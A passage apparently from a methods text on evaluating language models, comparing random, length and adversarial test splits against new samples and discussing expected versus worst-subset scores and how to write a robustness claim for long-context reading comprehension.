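Instead of looking for a weak subset, researchers can hold back an unusual part of a dataset and use it to estimate how a model will do on data it hasn't met yet. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested this on seven language tasks, none of them reading comprehension. They compared three ways of choosing the test examples:

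- at random;
- by length, with roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set;
- adversarially, by picking a random example and its nearest neighbours, so that the test set differs as much as possible from the training set.

They then tested on new samples, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year. For four of the tasks, the table gives the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided.

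| Task | Random split | Length split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Noticing two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Sorting news headlines | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Søgaard and colleagues found that random splits overestimated performance on new data in all seven tasks, length splits in five, and adversarial splits in four. Even deliberately difficult test sets were therefore often too optimistic. They conclude that several independently collected test sets are best and biased splits are next best.

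Nearly nine tenths of the random splits' total squared error comes from the word-classification and swapped-words tasks, where the new sample came from a different collection of books. Random splits predicted scores much more accurately on the other tasks. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that SQuAD's random split predicted scores on new Wikipedia questions to within about 1.5 points on average, but not scores on product reviews.

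*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) later compared random and adversarial data splits for models that divide words into their meaningful parts, in 19 languages. When the new data were a random sample, random splits predicted the scores more accurately, and adversarial splits predicted scores that were too low. When the new data were deliberately different, adversarial splits were off by 0.09 F1 on average and random splits by 0.15.

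No split is right for every purpose, as *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) also concludes in a review of the field. A random split estimates performance on data similar to the training data. A length split tests whether a model can handle texts longer than those it was trained on, but its score shouldn't be used to predict performance on product reviews.

### Worst subset or expected use?

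Researchers should publish the score and size of every subset they tested, including those with unremarkable results. Readers can then correct for the number of tests and calculate an average score weighted to their own mix of questions.

The first is the expected score in use, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where the shares $w_k$ come from the questions people will ask. In Roig's document collections of 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 81.7% of single-document questions and 60.7% of multi-document questions correctly. An office where 90% of the questions concern a single document could expect about 79.6%, and one with an even mix could expect 71.2%. This score is useful to an organisation that knows its mix of questions and for which all mistakes are about equally serious.

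The alternative is the lowest subset score, here 60.7%. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so any mix of the tested subsets will score at least this high, provided the subset scores carry over to the new texts. The lowest score is the better number if the mix is unknown or likely to change, if mistakes in that subset are especially serious, or if the same people always end up in the weak subset. For example, an analyst who only asks questions about several documents at once gets 60.7%, whatever the office average is.

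*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) is about using AI-generated answers in place of human survey participants. It recommends reporting the worst group's result alongside the average, because the worst group's result describes the people most likely to be harmed by an error. The same rule would be useful for reporting reading-comprehension results.

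When subsets are small, the lowest score tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on that subset. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on all of ten subsets. With 50 questions in each, the lowest of the ten scores will be around 71% on average, just by chance, compared with around 78% with 1,000 questions. A test with many small subsets can therefore make a model look unreliable even when it is equally accurate on all of them. Testing the weakest subset again with new questions removes this bias.

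### Writing a robustness claim

A claim such as "the model is robust to long contexts" is too vague unless it specifies the model and its settings, the kinds of questions and texts, and the range of lengths and positions tested. It should also include the lowest subset score, a comparison score, and the uncertainty of both the lowest score and the gap between the two. Untested cases should be listed too, since readers will otherwise assume that the claim covers them.

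Here is an example with invented figures. The intervals allow for 20 comparisons, so they also cover the selection of the lowest score.

> We tested version 2.1 of the model, with its default settings, on 1,000 English questions. Each question concerns a different news article and has its answer in a single passage. We placed that passage at five positions in contexts of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, filled with other articles from the same month. We chose all 20 combinations before the test and publish all 20 scores. Average accuracy was 88.9%. The lowest score was 84.0% (interval 80.2% to 87.2%), with the passage in the middle of 32,000 tokens. With the passage alone, the model scored 91.0%, so the largest loss was 7.0 points (interval 3.8 to 10.2). We did not test longer contexts, other languages or kinds of text, questions that need several passages, or questions without an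 answer.
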